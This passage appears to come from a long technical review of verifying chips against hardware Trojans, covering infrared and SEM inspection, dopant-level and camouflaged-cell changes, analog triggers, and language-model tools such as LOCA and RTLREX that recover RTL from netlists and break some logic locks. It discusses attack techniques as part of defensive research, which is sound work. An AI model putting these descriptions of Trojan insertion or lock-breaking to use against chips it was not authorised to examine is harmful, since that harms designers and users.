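A simple scan chain does not meet this condition on a small-featured chip, since a Trojan that alters one gate could fake the answer with a handful of others. The designer therefore needs a test that takes more extra hardware to fake. Huang suggests a checksum that mixes data from the chip's normal operation with data from the test. To fake it, the Trojan would have to track what an unaltered chip would have stored, which he assumes takes one flip-flop and a few gates per bit. On that assumption, a 100-bit checksum would take about 100 extra flip-flops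 to fake, several times his limit for a 22-nanometre chip. He also proposes running the test at high speed, so that the extra gates must sit close to the circuit they imitate rather than be scattered across the chip.

| Chip generation | What infrared imaging can establish | What the test should require |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | Roughly how many gates there are | A simple scan chain may be enough |
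| 22 nm | No more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops | Dozens of extra gates to cheat, by splitting the chain into segments with unpredictable data |
| Most advanced | Only larger additions | Hundreds of extra gates to cheat, with more segments and other design measures |

The middle row leaves less margin than it appears to, because a flip-flop takes up as much room as several simple gates. A Trojan of a few dozen gates could therefore still be small enough for the image to miss. Huang has also become more cautious. In 2023 he calculated that a few bits of checksum would be enough at 28 nanometres, well below the couple of dozen flip-flops he later gave for 22 nanometres.

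Neither half of the argument is proved yet. Huang hopes to find a mathematical method for calculating the least logic that could fake a given test, but he had not found one when he finished his 2024 series of posts. An attacker might also need fewer gates by using storage already on the chip.

### What the manufacturer has to provide

The back of the chip must be free of plastic, paint and film, and preferably polished. Many manufacturers only grind it, which leaves fine ridges that reflect the light in bright streaks and hide the circuits. Polishing isn't difficult or unusual, but the customer has to ask for it. The silicon should also contain few added impurities. Intel's wafers appear to contain many, and Huang compares photographing them with an LED to driving through fog with the headlights on full beam. A laser with a narrower range of wavelengths gave promising early results.

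The inspector also needs the test patterns and access to the scan chain. Manufacturers keep the patterns secret and often disable the chain permanently after the factory test, because a thief could use it to read out everything the chip has stored. Huang's compromise is to let the buyer run the test once and then disable the chain.

Finally, a gate count is of little use without the design, or at least pictures of a chip already known to be genuine, to compare it with. As with a comparison against the layout file, a match does not rule out that the design itself is malicious.

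Infrared imaging does not show the upper wiring, even on a chip that meets all these conditions. Huang's talk gives the example of an encryption circuit that scrambles data by passing it through the same logic 14 times. An attacker changes the connections in the middle layers, perhaps only a via, so that just two of the passes affect the result. The chip still decrypts its own messages, takes the usual time and draws about the usual power. It has no extra gates, so the infrared image is identical. Delayering a sample could expose the change, but checking a chip that will stay in use would require an electrical test that exercises the altered connection or a mathematical analysis of the encrypted messages.

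Spare gates create a similar opening. Many commercial chips contain unused gates so that engineers can later fix a mistake by changing only the metal layers, and an attacker could use them the same way. Drawing on other researchers' work, Huang proposes including the spare gates in the scan chain, so that the test shows if someone has connected them to something else.

Infrared inspection fails if there is metal on the back of the chip. Huang confirms that it cannot work on chips with back-side power delivery, which puts the power wiring behind the transistors. For the most advanced chips, the only reliable alternative he knows of is X-ray ptychography. He therefore suggests leaving the main processor uninspected and moving secret keys to a separate, older-generation chip designed for inspection.

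### A chip made for inspection

Huang has since released such a chip. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes a 22-nanometre security chip, about four millimetres on a side, in a package that exposes its back. The code for every part that computes on data is public. Some other parts, including the USB interface and the internal data bus, are closed, but they should only pass data along unchanged. His company, Baochip, offered a small circuit board with the chip for $9.50 in a 2026 crowdfunding campaign. The sales page says buyers can see the "actual transistors" with a modified microscope camera. This overstates the visible detail, because a whole gate at 22 nanometres may cover only a few pixels.

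So far, Huang has published most about checking the chip's memory. A few kilobytes of hidden memory would not noticeably change the chip's size or power use, and software could not find the memory if it switched on only after a secret sequence of commands. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), he shows that infrared imaging can rule out such a block. Memory blocks are large enough to count in images from even a basic home camera, and the number on the Baochip-1x matches the public code.

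An attacker might instead enlarge an existing block. One of the chip's memories holds 1,024 words of 32 bits each. The image shows 16 column circuits on each side of a central strip, which confirms the 32 bits, so a wider memory would be noticeable. The rows are too fine to see, but 1,024 words use every address the block's circuits can select. Even one extra row would need another level of selection circuitry, which should be visible.

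Someone at the factory who could redesign the memory by hand might still add a 128-bit row, enough to hold an encryption key of a common size. Huang thinks a scan would probably reveal the row at 22 nanometres, but he cannot rule out that it would go undetected. He estimates that at most a few dozen bytes could stay hidden. The detailed images behind this analysis came from an expensive laser-scanning microscope. His own machine shows many of the same features, though less clearly.

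The Baochip-1x also contains a proprietary Arm processor that its users did not ask for. Another company, Crossbar, was designing the chip with this processor and let Huang add his own processors in unused space. Huang could not have afforded to make the chip otherwise. The manufacturer disables the Arm processor before sale, but an infrared picture can presumably show only that the processor is there, not whether it is off. The Arm processor also contains many flip-flops that an attacker might be able to reconnect through the upper wiring without adding any gates.

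## Checking a chip against its design file, and changes the images miss

Infrared images can set an upper bound on the amount of hidden circuitry in a chip, but they blur individual gates. An electron microscope shows each cell separately, so an inspector who has the layout file can check every cell against it, but the process destroys the examined chip.

### Why comparison is easier than recovery

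An inspector with the layout file already knows that the gate in the earlier example should be a NAND, and only has to decide whether the image shows one. To recover an unknown netlist, they would have to identify the cell from among perhaps hundreds of types, then trace every wire connected to it.

Mistakes also do less harm in a comparison than in netlist recovery. A misread cell makes a recovered netlist wrong, often without any sign of the error. In a comparison, the misread cell usually disagrees with the design file, so the software flags it and a person can check the image. Mistaking an altered cell for the original is rarer but dangerous.

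The design file is also a better reference than another chip. Some methods for finding hardware Trojans compare the suspect chip with a "golden" chip known to be clean. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, point out that a buyer who distrusts the factory can't count on having one. The designer can keep a copy of the file that the factory never touches.

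Electrical tests are cheaper than microscopy but easier to evade. Most Trojans, as Knechtel and colleagues explain, have a trigger, which waits for a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. Factory tests look for manufacturing defects and are unlikely to set off the trigger. Measuring the chip's power consumption can expose a Trojan that has not been triggered, but Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, write that such methods typically miss anything more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. On a chip with a million gates, a Trojan of fewer than 100 gates would probably escape. (When they wrote, in 2013, nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice.)

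Designers can try to leave an attacker no room for extra circuitry, but this is hard to do completely. Knechtel and colleagues organised a contest in which four teams, of 23 chip designers in total, hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process and three attackers then tried to insert Trojans into them. The designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080, yet even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. A buyer worried about the factory therefore still has a reason to inspect the chips it delivers.

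### An experiment on four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the most complete public test of such an inspection. Moos had designed several chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. They could not alter finished chips, but a comparison works much the same whichever side is changed. Moos therefore altered the files, and his colleagues looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

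Each of the four altered design files contained ten changes at random positions, for a total of 40 among 3,410,580 cells. Four of the ten changes put a filler cell where the chip had a working logic cell, so the chip looked as if the factory had added logic in unused space. The other six put in a different logic cell of the same size, as if the factory had replaced one gate with another.

The team worked from the back of the chip. They milled the package open, dissolved the silicon underneath the transistors with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed cells with an SEM. Because the cells are at the bottom of the stack, the team had to expose only one surface instead of a dozen or more.

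The picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 SEM images, according to Ruhr University Bochum. Stitching them together left the mosaic slightly trapezoidal, so the team had to correct its perspective as well as scale and rotate it to match the design file. The software could then use the positions in the file to cut out a small picture of every cell.

To find added logic, the software looked for vias where the design file showed filler cells, because logic cells have vias and filler cells do not. To find replaced cells, it used template matching to compare one reference cell of each type with every other cell that had the same label in the file. Where different types looked too similar, it compared only via positions.

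| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
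| Analysis time | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software flagged 367 cells on that chip, of which seven were real changes, and the rest made up most of the 517 false alarms across all the chips. Checking each flagged cell for a minute would take one person about six hours, which is tolerable for a chip with nearly 1.5 million cells.

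Dirt caused some of the false alarms. Puschner and colleagues count 161 cells affected by dust or debris, and Puschner told the university that a single hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

The hours in the table are for areas of only one or two square millimetres and exclude preparation time. They don't rise steadily as features shrink, since the 40-nanometre chip took longest.

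The inspector needs little of the design for this check. The layout files in the team's published dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contain only cell outlines with anonymous labels. Cells of the same type share a label, but the labels don't show what any cell does, except that they mark the filler. A chipmaker could therefore let an inspector check the cells without handing over the full design.

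### How far the result reaches

The samples are too small to estimate the detection rate precisely. The method found three of the six replaced cells at 28 nanometres, which is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. It found all 18 replaced cells on the three older chips, but that result is also compatible with missing nearly one in five.

A working Trojan might also be easier or harder to find than these random changes. It would probably need several altered cells, and finding any one of them would expose it. If each had an independent 50% chance of detection, a Trojan of five cells would escape only about 3% of the time. But a competent attacker would look for replacements that resemble the originals rather than choose the cells at random.

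The experiment also covered only the cells. An attacker who moved a via in the middle layers, as in Huang's encryption example, would leave every cell unchanged and pass the check. To check the wiring too, a laboratory would have to remove and photograph the layers one by one. At its best, SAMSEM would make about 6,200 errors on a chip with a million wires. An inspector with the layout file would get a list of places where the images and the file disagree, and could work through it in roughly 100 hours at a minute each. Without the file, someone recovering an unknown netlist would first have to find the errors.

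Puschner and colleagues also assume that the original layout has no backdoors, which comparing a chip against that layout cannot check. The 28-nanometre process is old, and Knechtel and colleagues note that inspection becomes harder on more advanced ones. The drop in detection at 28 nanometres is consistent with this.

### Cells that look alike

The three misses may have happened because the 28-nanometre images were noisier than the others, or because the cells themselves look more alike. A better microscope might reduce the noise but would not make the cells easier to tell apart if their shapes are similar. Dorschel and colleagues studied these same images to separate the two causes, and found the lookalike cells described earlier.

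Their program compares each cell's vias with an averaged pattern for every cell type of about the same size. It flags a cell only if another type fits better than the one in the design file. A false via caused by noise usually worsens the fit with every type equally, so it rarely triggers an alarm. With this method, they found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40. At 65 nanometres, they rose from six to more than 5,000 because of the bright blemishes in those images. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods because they fail for different reasons.

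So better software was enough to find the missed cells in the existing images. But the random changes had not included the hardest cases. To look for these, the team scored every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. The score is the share of vias that coincide when one cell is laid over the other. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75, and if the patterns are identical, it is 1.

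The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.50 for the 28-nanometre chip. Five pairs of cells on the 28-nanometre chip scored exactly 1, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres. If a factory swapped the two cells in such a pair, the program could detect the swap only by chance. Sharper images of the same features would not help, because the vias are in the same places in both cells. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse on newer processes. That is plausible, since tighter packing leaves less room for variety, but they studied only one 28-nanometre library.

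To show that such swaps could matter, they altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Two swapped cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. They did not manufacture either version. This Trojan is hard to detect with a microscope, but it becomes obvious to a user as soon as a program does something the processor should have forbidden. A version that stayed inactive until triggered would need many more swaps.

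A designer can make these swaps visible by leaving lookalike cells out of the design. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. This increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, with a similarly small effect on timing. A factory could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. The rule doesn't help with chips that already contain the lookalikes.

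### Changed doping

Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. A factory can also change the inside of a cell. Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon. N-type dopants let the silicon conduct through negative charges, and p-type dopants through positive ones. A transistor works only if each part has the right type of dopant.

In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that changing the dopant type in parts of a gate can fix its output at 0 or 1 without moving any metal or polysilicon. If someone used this method to fix the output of the NAND gate in the earlier example at 1, the flip-flop would store 1 on every clock tick, but the images would still show an ordinary NAND.

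A scan test would catch that change, because the tester would load 1 and 1 and fail to get 0. Becker and colleagues therefore chose a circuit that is much harder to test. They modified a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers for purposes such as encryption keys. The modified version kept only as much randomness as the attacker chose. With 32 bits, for example, there would be about 4.3 billion possible numbers, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. The numbers would still look random to anyone who did not know the secret. They passed NIST's statistical tests, and the circuit passed its own built-in test.

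Becker and colleagues described dopant changes as practically invisible to the usual kind of inspection. They acknowledged that a dedicated set-up might reveal the dopant type, but thought it impractical for millions of small transistors. It was reasonable to assume the changes would be hard to see, since even in heavily doped silicon only about one atom in 240 is a dopant.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an ordinary SEM can detect the difference through an effect called passive voltage contrast. At a suitable beam energy, the beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it puts in, so the surface becomes positively charged. This charge pulls some of the escaping electrons back, so fewer reach the detector and the spot looks dark. A spot connected to a large conducting region stays bright because electrons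 flow in to replace the lost ones. The doping determines how large that region is, because current flows easily in only one direction across a boundary between p-type and n-type silicon.

The team tested this on a 180-nanometre chip whose designers had used the same trick to hide the functions of some cells. They polished the chip down to the layer of contacts just above the silicon. The differently doped cells looked almost the same under an optical microscope, but in the SEM their contacts differed visibly in brightness.

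This kind of inspection takes more pictures because it needs higher magnification. A region of either type can lie in a larger region of either type, which gives four combinations. Sugawara and colleagues found that only one of them stood out at a magnification of 1,500, and they needed about 6,000 to separate all four. Four times the magnification means 16 times as many pictures. They estimated that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would need 77 pictures at the lower magnification, so it would need over 1,200 at the higher one.

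An inspector can therefore see doping changes, but only by looking for them specifically. The evidence comes from an old process with large, flat transistors, and the test involved only complete changes of dopant type, not the subtler changes Becker and colleagues also describe, which merely weaken a transistor. Dorschel and colleagues expect good dopant-sensitive images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to produce. An inspector with limited time could limit the method to circuits where a few altered gates would do the most damage, such as random-number generators.

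### Camouflaged cells

Designers themselves sometimes hide a cell's function to stop competitors from copying the chip. Early camouflaged cells had a distinctive layout that could be, say, a NAND or a NOR, depending on which contacts really conducted. A reverse engineer could see which cells were camouflaged and concentrate on those. Software could often work out their functions within minutes, according to Farheen, Botero and colleagues (2021), in *Proof of Reverse Engineering Barrier*.

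A newer type, the covert gate, looks like an ordinary cell but has at least one input that does nothing. If input b of the earlier NAND gate were such a dummy, the gate would compute "not a". The recovered netlist would show "not (a and b)", which is wrong only when a is 1 and b is 0. Because any gate on the chip might be covert, the reverse engineer has to suspect all of them.

Farheen and colleagues tested whether an SEM could detect the dummies. They made a sample with real contacts and dummy contacts interrupted by a 17-nanometre insulating film. In theory, a dummy contact should charge differently under the beam, which should make it detectable, as it did the doping in Sugawara and colleagues' work. The team tried beam energies from 1 to 25 kiloelectronvolts and dwell times from 3 to 320 microseconds per pixel, and also used machine learning to sort the images. The brightness of real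 and dummy contacts overlapped too much to tell them apart. One group of contacts looked clearly darker, but these were real contacts with less material attached to hold charge. The team thinks the film was thin enough for charge to leak across.

This was a small prototype, and some of its gold contacts had failed in manufacture. Several of the researchers had invented covert gates, so they had an interest in finding them undetectable. *Scalable IP Mimicry* (2025), which builds on covert gates, calls them the state of the art because nobody has published a successful reverse engineering of them. That may be partly because few people have tried. Covert gates also depend on changed doping in some of their transistors. Sugawara and colleagues' result suggests that this doping might be visible, although the changed area is in a different place from the ones they tested.

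Designers can extend the deception from single gates to whole circuits. Fan, Koblah and Forte (2026), in *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging*, disguised small parts of one cipher as parts of another, for example making a block of the PRESENT cipher look like a block of the widely used AES. A neural network trained to identify circuits scored 0.95 out of 1 at recognising the decoy function and 0.05 at recognising the real one. The disguise added only 2% to the block's area.

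Camouflage makes a chip harder to check even when the inspector has the layout file. The file may specify which contacts should be dummies, but if the images can't distinguish them from working contacts, the inspector can't confirm that the factory followed it. Sugawara and colleagues describe this conflict as a game between a hider and a seeker. People want the hider to win when a designer is protecting a circuit but not when an attacker has planted a Trojan, and the seeker uses the same microscope in both cases.

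### Analog changes

A netlist treats every signal as a 0 or a 1, but real signals are voltages that rise and fall gradually, and an attacker can use the values in between. *TAAL* (2019), a paper on attacks against protected circuits, describes a trigger that collects a little charge each time a certain wire switches. The charge normally leaks away, but it builds up if the wire switches unusually often, and sets off the Trojan once it passes a threshold. This trigger needs only a handful of transistors, far fewer than a digital circuit that counted the switching. *T-TER* (2019), a paper on defending chips against A2, the best-known Trojan of this kind, calls A2's trigger ideal because it is stealthy, controllable and small.

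Even a small trigger is a physical object, so a check like the one by Puschner and colleagues has a chance of finding it if it sits where the layout file shows filler. Someone recovering an unknown netlist would find it harder to spot, because chips contain many harmless capacitors that steady the power supply, and one more would not look suspicious.

The second analog change in *TAAL* needs no added transistors. When two wires run close together, a voltage change in one slightly disturbs the other. An attacker can reroute or lengthen wires so that the disturbance is strong enough to flip a bit. An SEM image of the wiring layer would show the altered wires, but a netlist records only which gates are connected, not how close their wires run. The recovered netlist would be correct but would not reveal the attack. Comparing the images directly with the layout file would keep the information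 about wire positions, provided that the laboratory had photographed the wiring.

Sensor circuits are even harder to check, since most of their signals are analog. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes Trojans that respond to a carefully shaped physical signal from outside. They exploit normal effects, such as an amplifier reaching the limit of its range, so there is little or no suspicious logic to find. According to the paper, they can evade both visual inspection and the usual digital checks.

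### Stored contents

A chip can match its layout file exactly and still misbehave because of what its memories contain. Many chips run firmware, low-level software that controls the hardware. How much of the firmware an image reveals depends on the type of memory.

The factory builds the contents of read-only memory into the transistors or wiring, so a laboratory can read the bits from sufficiently detailed images. Flash memory stores each bit as trapped electric charge, which ordinary images don't show. Researchers have read flash memory with passive voltage contrast, the effect that reveals doping, but on old chips with features of 210 and 350 nanometres. Working memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off, before the chip reaches the microscope.

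Chips also store permanent settings that turn parts of the circuit on or off, so a circuit visible in the images, like the Arm processor in the Baochip-1x, may be inactive.

Devices often load their firmware from a separate memory chip each time they start, and the owner or manufacturer can replace it later. An inspector would have to check the firmware on the working device, for example by comparing the firmware's digital fingerprint with an approved version's, and repeat the check after every update.

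## Working out what a recovered netlist does

A laboratory that recovers a chip's netlist without a single mistake knows every gate and connection, but may still have no idea what the chip does. The netlist lacks the names the designer chose, and usually the boundaries between modules, such as a processor core and a cipher. Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues explain in *GNN-RE* (2021) that design software often merges modules so that it can optimise their gates together. The netlist also doesn't show which bits form a single number, a group that engineers call a word. A designer can add two 32-bit numbers with one plus sign, but in the netlist each number is 32 separate wires, and nothing shows that they belong together.

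A three-bit counter shows the problem. Its netlist might contain these entries, scattered among thousands of others:

    XOR  g5  (.A(n20), .B(n7), .Y(n15));
    DFF  g12 (.C(n2), .D(n9), .Q(n4));
    AND  g18 (.A(n4), .B(n31), .Y(n20));
    DFF  g27 (.C(n2), .D(n15), .Q(n7));
    NOT  g33 (.A(n4), .Y(n9));
    DFF  g41 (.C(n2), .D(n12), .Q(n31));
    XOR  g58 (.A(n4), .B(n31), .Y(n12));

The three flip-flops hold the bits n4, n31 and n7. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, so it flips one input whenever the other is 1. On every clock tick, n4 flips. The bit n31 flips if n4 was 1, and n7 flips if both n4 and n31 were 1. This is how carrying works in binary addition, so the circuit counts from 0 to 7 and starts again. In RTL, the whole circuit is one line:

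    always @(posedge clk) count <= count + 1;

In *Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation*, Rao and Sisco (2024) use a similar counter to show how software can put the bits in order. The next value of n4 depends only on n4, that of n31 on two bits, and that of n7 on all three, so the order must be n4, n31, n7. The software must first identify which flip-flops belong together. Rao and Sisco's program groups flip-flops that share an enable signal, which controls when they store a new value. This can group too many flip-flops. In one multiplier, the program merged all the registers into one because they shared an enable signal.

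### Grouping and labelling gates

Karadağ and colleagues divide interpreting a netlist into four steps: splitting it into groups of gates, identifying each group, recovering the algorithm the groups carry out together, and understanding that algorithm. Most research has dealt with the first two.

*WordRev*, a program from 2013, looks for multi-bit words in a netlist. The bits of a word usually pass through the same operations together, so once the program has found one word, it can follow the surrounding logic to find others.

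HAL is an open-source tool for human analysts. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) compares it to programs for reverse-engineering software. HAL displays the netlist as a graph, and analysts can explore it, run scripts on it and mark groups of gates as they identify them. One add-on searches for state machines, which are circuits that step through a fixed set of states and control the rest of the design. A state machine's next state depends on its current one, so the flip-flops that store the state form a loop that a standard graph algorithm can find. This often works badly on real designs because other feedback joins the control logic and the circuits that handle data into one enormous loop.

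DANA, an add-on for HAL, groups flip-flops into registers (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020, *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*). It first replaces all the logic between flip-flops with simple arrows. Every flip-flop starts in its own group. DANA then merges and splits groups using clues such as shared control signals or data arriving from the same place. It tries these clues in different combinations, chooses the best grouping by a vote among the results, and repeats the process until the grouping stops changing.

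Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine open-source designs with up to 144,303 gates. Most scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the original registers. Analyzing OpenTitan, a security chip design with about 90,000 gates, took 16 minutes on a laptop. The recovered registers also exposed a simple Trojan that leaked a secret key, because its data path had no legitimate purpose in the design.

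GNN-RE uses a graph neural network to label each gate as part of an adder, multiplier or other unit. The network starts with a few facts about each gate, such as the types of gate nearby. It then repeatedly combines these with the facts about neighbouring gates, so each gate's description covers more of the circuit with each round. Alrahis and colleagues report an average accuracy of 98.82%, which would leave nearly 1,200 wrong labels in a netlist of 100,000 gates.

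Accuracy also depends on how the designer built the arithmetic. In *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*, Zhao and Shamsi point out that these networks learn from a circuit's structure, which can change while its function stays the same. In *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained on the original GNN-RE data scored 97.1% on the original test circuits, but 92.8% on circuits that did the same arithmetic with different kinds of adder and multiplier.

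### Recovering code with language models

Labels and groups help an analyst, but they are not code. Language models can write RTL from a description, but Efe and colleagues found that giving a model the whole netlist and asking for the RTL rarely works. In November 2026 they published LOCA (Logic Cone Attack), which gives the model small pieces of the netlist instead.

A logic cone is all the logic that feeds one point in the circuit, traced back to the nearest flip-flops or outside inputs. In the counter, the cone for n7 contains the AND gate g18 and the XOR gate g5. LOCA extracts a cone for every flip-flop and every output, then combines the cones of related flip-flops. For the counter, one combined piece would contain all the logic that determines its next value. LOCA splits pieces with more than 600 gates.

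Each piece goes to a separate language-model agent, which rewrites it as compact RTL without seeing the rest of the netlist. A formal checker tries to prove that the new code behaves exactly like the original gates. If it finds a difference, it gives the agent an example of it, and the agent can retry up to twice. If every attempt fails, LOCA keeps the original gates for that piece. Other agents join the pieces and remove repeated logic, with another proof after each change. Finally, the checker compares the finished code with the original netlist.

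A proof alone would be too easy to pass, because a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist is also equivalent to it. Efe and colleagues therefore measure how many Boolean operators, such as AND, XOR and NOT, the new code has eliminated:

    R = 1 - (operators in the code / operators in the netlist)

The counter's netlist has four such operators and its one line of RTL has none, so R is 100%. A direct copy has an R of 0%. Efe and colleagues counted a design as recovered if the code was proven equivalent and R was above 60%. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but LOCA recovered more designs than whole-netlist prompting at every threshold from 30% to 80%.

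The main test covered 21 pairs of a model and a design, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 pairs, compared with 6 for whole-netlist prompting. The difference in reliability was larger, with LOCA succeeding in 88 of 119 runs and the standard whole-netlist prompt in 7 of 152 replies. With Haiku, the cheapest model, the median run cost under a dollar for every design.

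Part of LOCA's advantage could come from its many model calls and the feedback it gets from a checker. To test this, the team gave a Haiku agent the whole netlist, the same checker and the budget that a LOCA run typically uses. The agent succeeded in 3 of 21 sessions, while LOCA with Haiku succeeded in 62 of 70 runs on the same seven designs. The way LOCA cuts the netlist also matters. Pieces of similar size from ordinary graph-partitioning software never led to a recovery, even with a proof for each piece, probably because the cuts separated gates that only make sense together.

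The models might also have memorised public designs during training. Sonnet recovered a public serial controller from its whole netlist in four of five replies, but failed all five times after the team changed the controller's behaviour in four places. LOCA recovered the changed version in all three runs with Haiku. On five designs the team kept out of LOCA's development, LOCA again did better than whole-netlist replies with every model, though by less with stronger models. Haiku succeeded in 80% of LOCA runs and 40% of whole-netlist replies, compared with 87% and 72% for Sonnet.

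Larger netlists are generally harder, but size alone is a poor guide:

| Design | Gates | Model | Successful LOCA runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator for two serial streams | 43 | Haiku | 9 of 10 |
| Small controller (b10) | 111 | Haiku | 0 of 10 |
| Same controller | 111 | GPT | 3 of 3 |
| Serial controller | 882 | Haiku | 9 of 10 |
| Very small processor (serv) | 1,648 | GPT | 3 of 3 |
| DES cipher | 3,375 | Sonnet | 0 of 3 |
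| Serial bus controller (spi) | 4,909 | Sonnet | 1 of 4 |
| Part of an Intel 80386 processor | 20,794 | GPT, earlier LOCA version | 1 of 2 |

Haiku failed on the small controller because several cones contained copies of the same logic, and the clean-up stage didn't remove enough of these copies. The final version of LOCA has not recovered anything larger than the 4,909-gate bus controller. The result for the 80386 also needed a script to reorder the declarations in the code.

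The team also checked whether a high R makes code easier to understand. They tested Haiku with 19 questions about the behaviour of one small design, using 42 equivalent versions of its code. It answered 44% correctly when R was below 20%, and 82 to 87% when R was 40% or more. It scored only 79% on the designer's own code. The test covered one model and one design, so it is weak evidence of how well a person would do.

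### Recovering arithmetic

*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also published in November, recovered much larger netlists of a simpler kind. Its circuits are combinational, so they have no flip-flops and their outputs depend only on the current inputs. RTLREX recovered all 30 netlists from a 2022 contest on recognising arithmetic, each with a proof; the best result reported for an earlier program was 26.

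In RTLREX, a language model directs specialised tools that feed chosen numbers into the circuit and search for a formula that explains the outputs. If none fits, the model selects what to try next. In one circuit, a sum of 511 added 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 subtracted 512. The model inferred that the circuit stored the sum as a signed 10-bit number, which can only hold values from −512 to 511, so 512 wraps round to −512. It corrected the code, which then passed the proof.

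The largest netlist had 91,584 gates, but the code recovered from it needed only 13 multiplications and 12 additions. A multiplier takes thousands of gates but is written as one symbol in RTL, so a large netlist full of multipliers can have a short description, though control logic rarely shrinks that much.

Tang and colleagues also tested RTLREX on 100 small functions, each given as a complete table of inputs and outputs. It produced correct code for all of them. For 80, the code showed a recognisable operation, often floating-point arithmetic in formats that AI chips use. For the other 20, the code was still a collection of Boolean operations. The same language model without the specialised tools produced correct code for 81.

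### What a proof of equivalence guarantees

The 91,584-gate netlist has 830 input bits, so simulation can test only a tiny fraction of its 2^830 possible inputs. A formal proof covers them all by showing that no input can make the two circuits differ.

Arithmetic offers one way to do this. Take a circuit that adds two bits, a and b. An XOR gate produces the sum bit s, and an AND gate produces the carry bit c. If the bits are ordinary numbers that can be 0 or 1, then:

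    s = a + b - 2ab
    c = ab
    s + 2c = a + b

The third line follows from the first two for every possible input. RTLREX uses small identities like this to simplify the difference between a large netlist and the proposed code. If the difference reduces to zero, the netlist and the code are equivalent.

A proof attempt can also run out of time without a result. Tang and colleagues note that WolFEx, the earlier program with 26 recoveries, could report a match if it found no difference before its time limit. RTLREX reports such cases as unknown. Efe and colleagues rechecked 152 LOCA results with other proof software, which confirmed 147 and ran out of time on the other five.

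Circuits with flip-flops need a stronger proof because their outputs also depend on earlier inputs. LOCA's proofs cover every sequence of inputs after one reset cycle, which is valuable for finding Trojans. Suppose a Trojan changes the output when a particular 64-bit number arrives. A billion random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of including that number, so recovered code that left out the Trojan would almost certainly pass simulation. It would fail the proof, so if the proof succeeds, the recovered code must contain the trigger.

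Someone still has to recognise the trigger in the code, where the language model could have given it an innocent-sounding name such as "test_mode". The proof does not show whether the behaviour is harmless or what the designer intended.

The proof also covers only digital outputs. A Trojan might leak a key through the chip's power consumption without changing any of them. Code without that Trojan would still be equivalent to the netlist, and LOCA might well remove the Trojan because it prefers the version with the fewest operators. An inspector should therefore look for gates in the netlist that have no effect on the outputs before relying on the shorter code. The proof doesn't cover behaviour before the first reset, analog effects or signal delays either.

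### Designs that resist interpretation

Efe and colleagues tested LOCA against several ways of protecting a netlist. Rearranging the gates without changing their function gave little protection. LOCA with Haiku still recovered the design in 35 of 39 runs, and three of the four failures occurred because a safeguard against cheating stopped the run.

Logic locking was more effective. It adds gates controlled by a secret key, and the circuit works properly only with the right key. In eight runs on three locked designs, LOCA recovered code for the locked circuit every time, but the key remained an unknown input, so it never recovered the original design. In a separate test on these locks, GPT guessed the correct key in 69 of 120 replies, and the Claude models did so in 6 of 150. Someone with only the netlist can't tell which guesses are right, but an inspector who also has a working chip could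 compare the chip's behaviour with the recovered code.

Another kind of lock keeps the circuit disabled until it receives a secret sequence of inputs. LOCA recovered these protected circuits in only 7 of 18 runs, but Haiku read the unlocking sequence directly from the netlist in 52 of 60 replies. This may be more useful to an inspector than to a thief, because a secret sequence can also trigger a Trojan. But Haiku's task was to find a sequence that was known to exist, in designs that had fewer than 900 gates before locking. Searching a whole chip for a trigger that may not exist is much harder.

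### From test netlists to imaged chips

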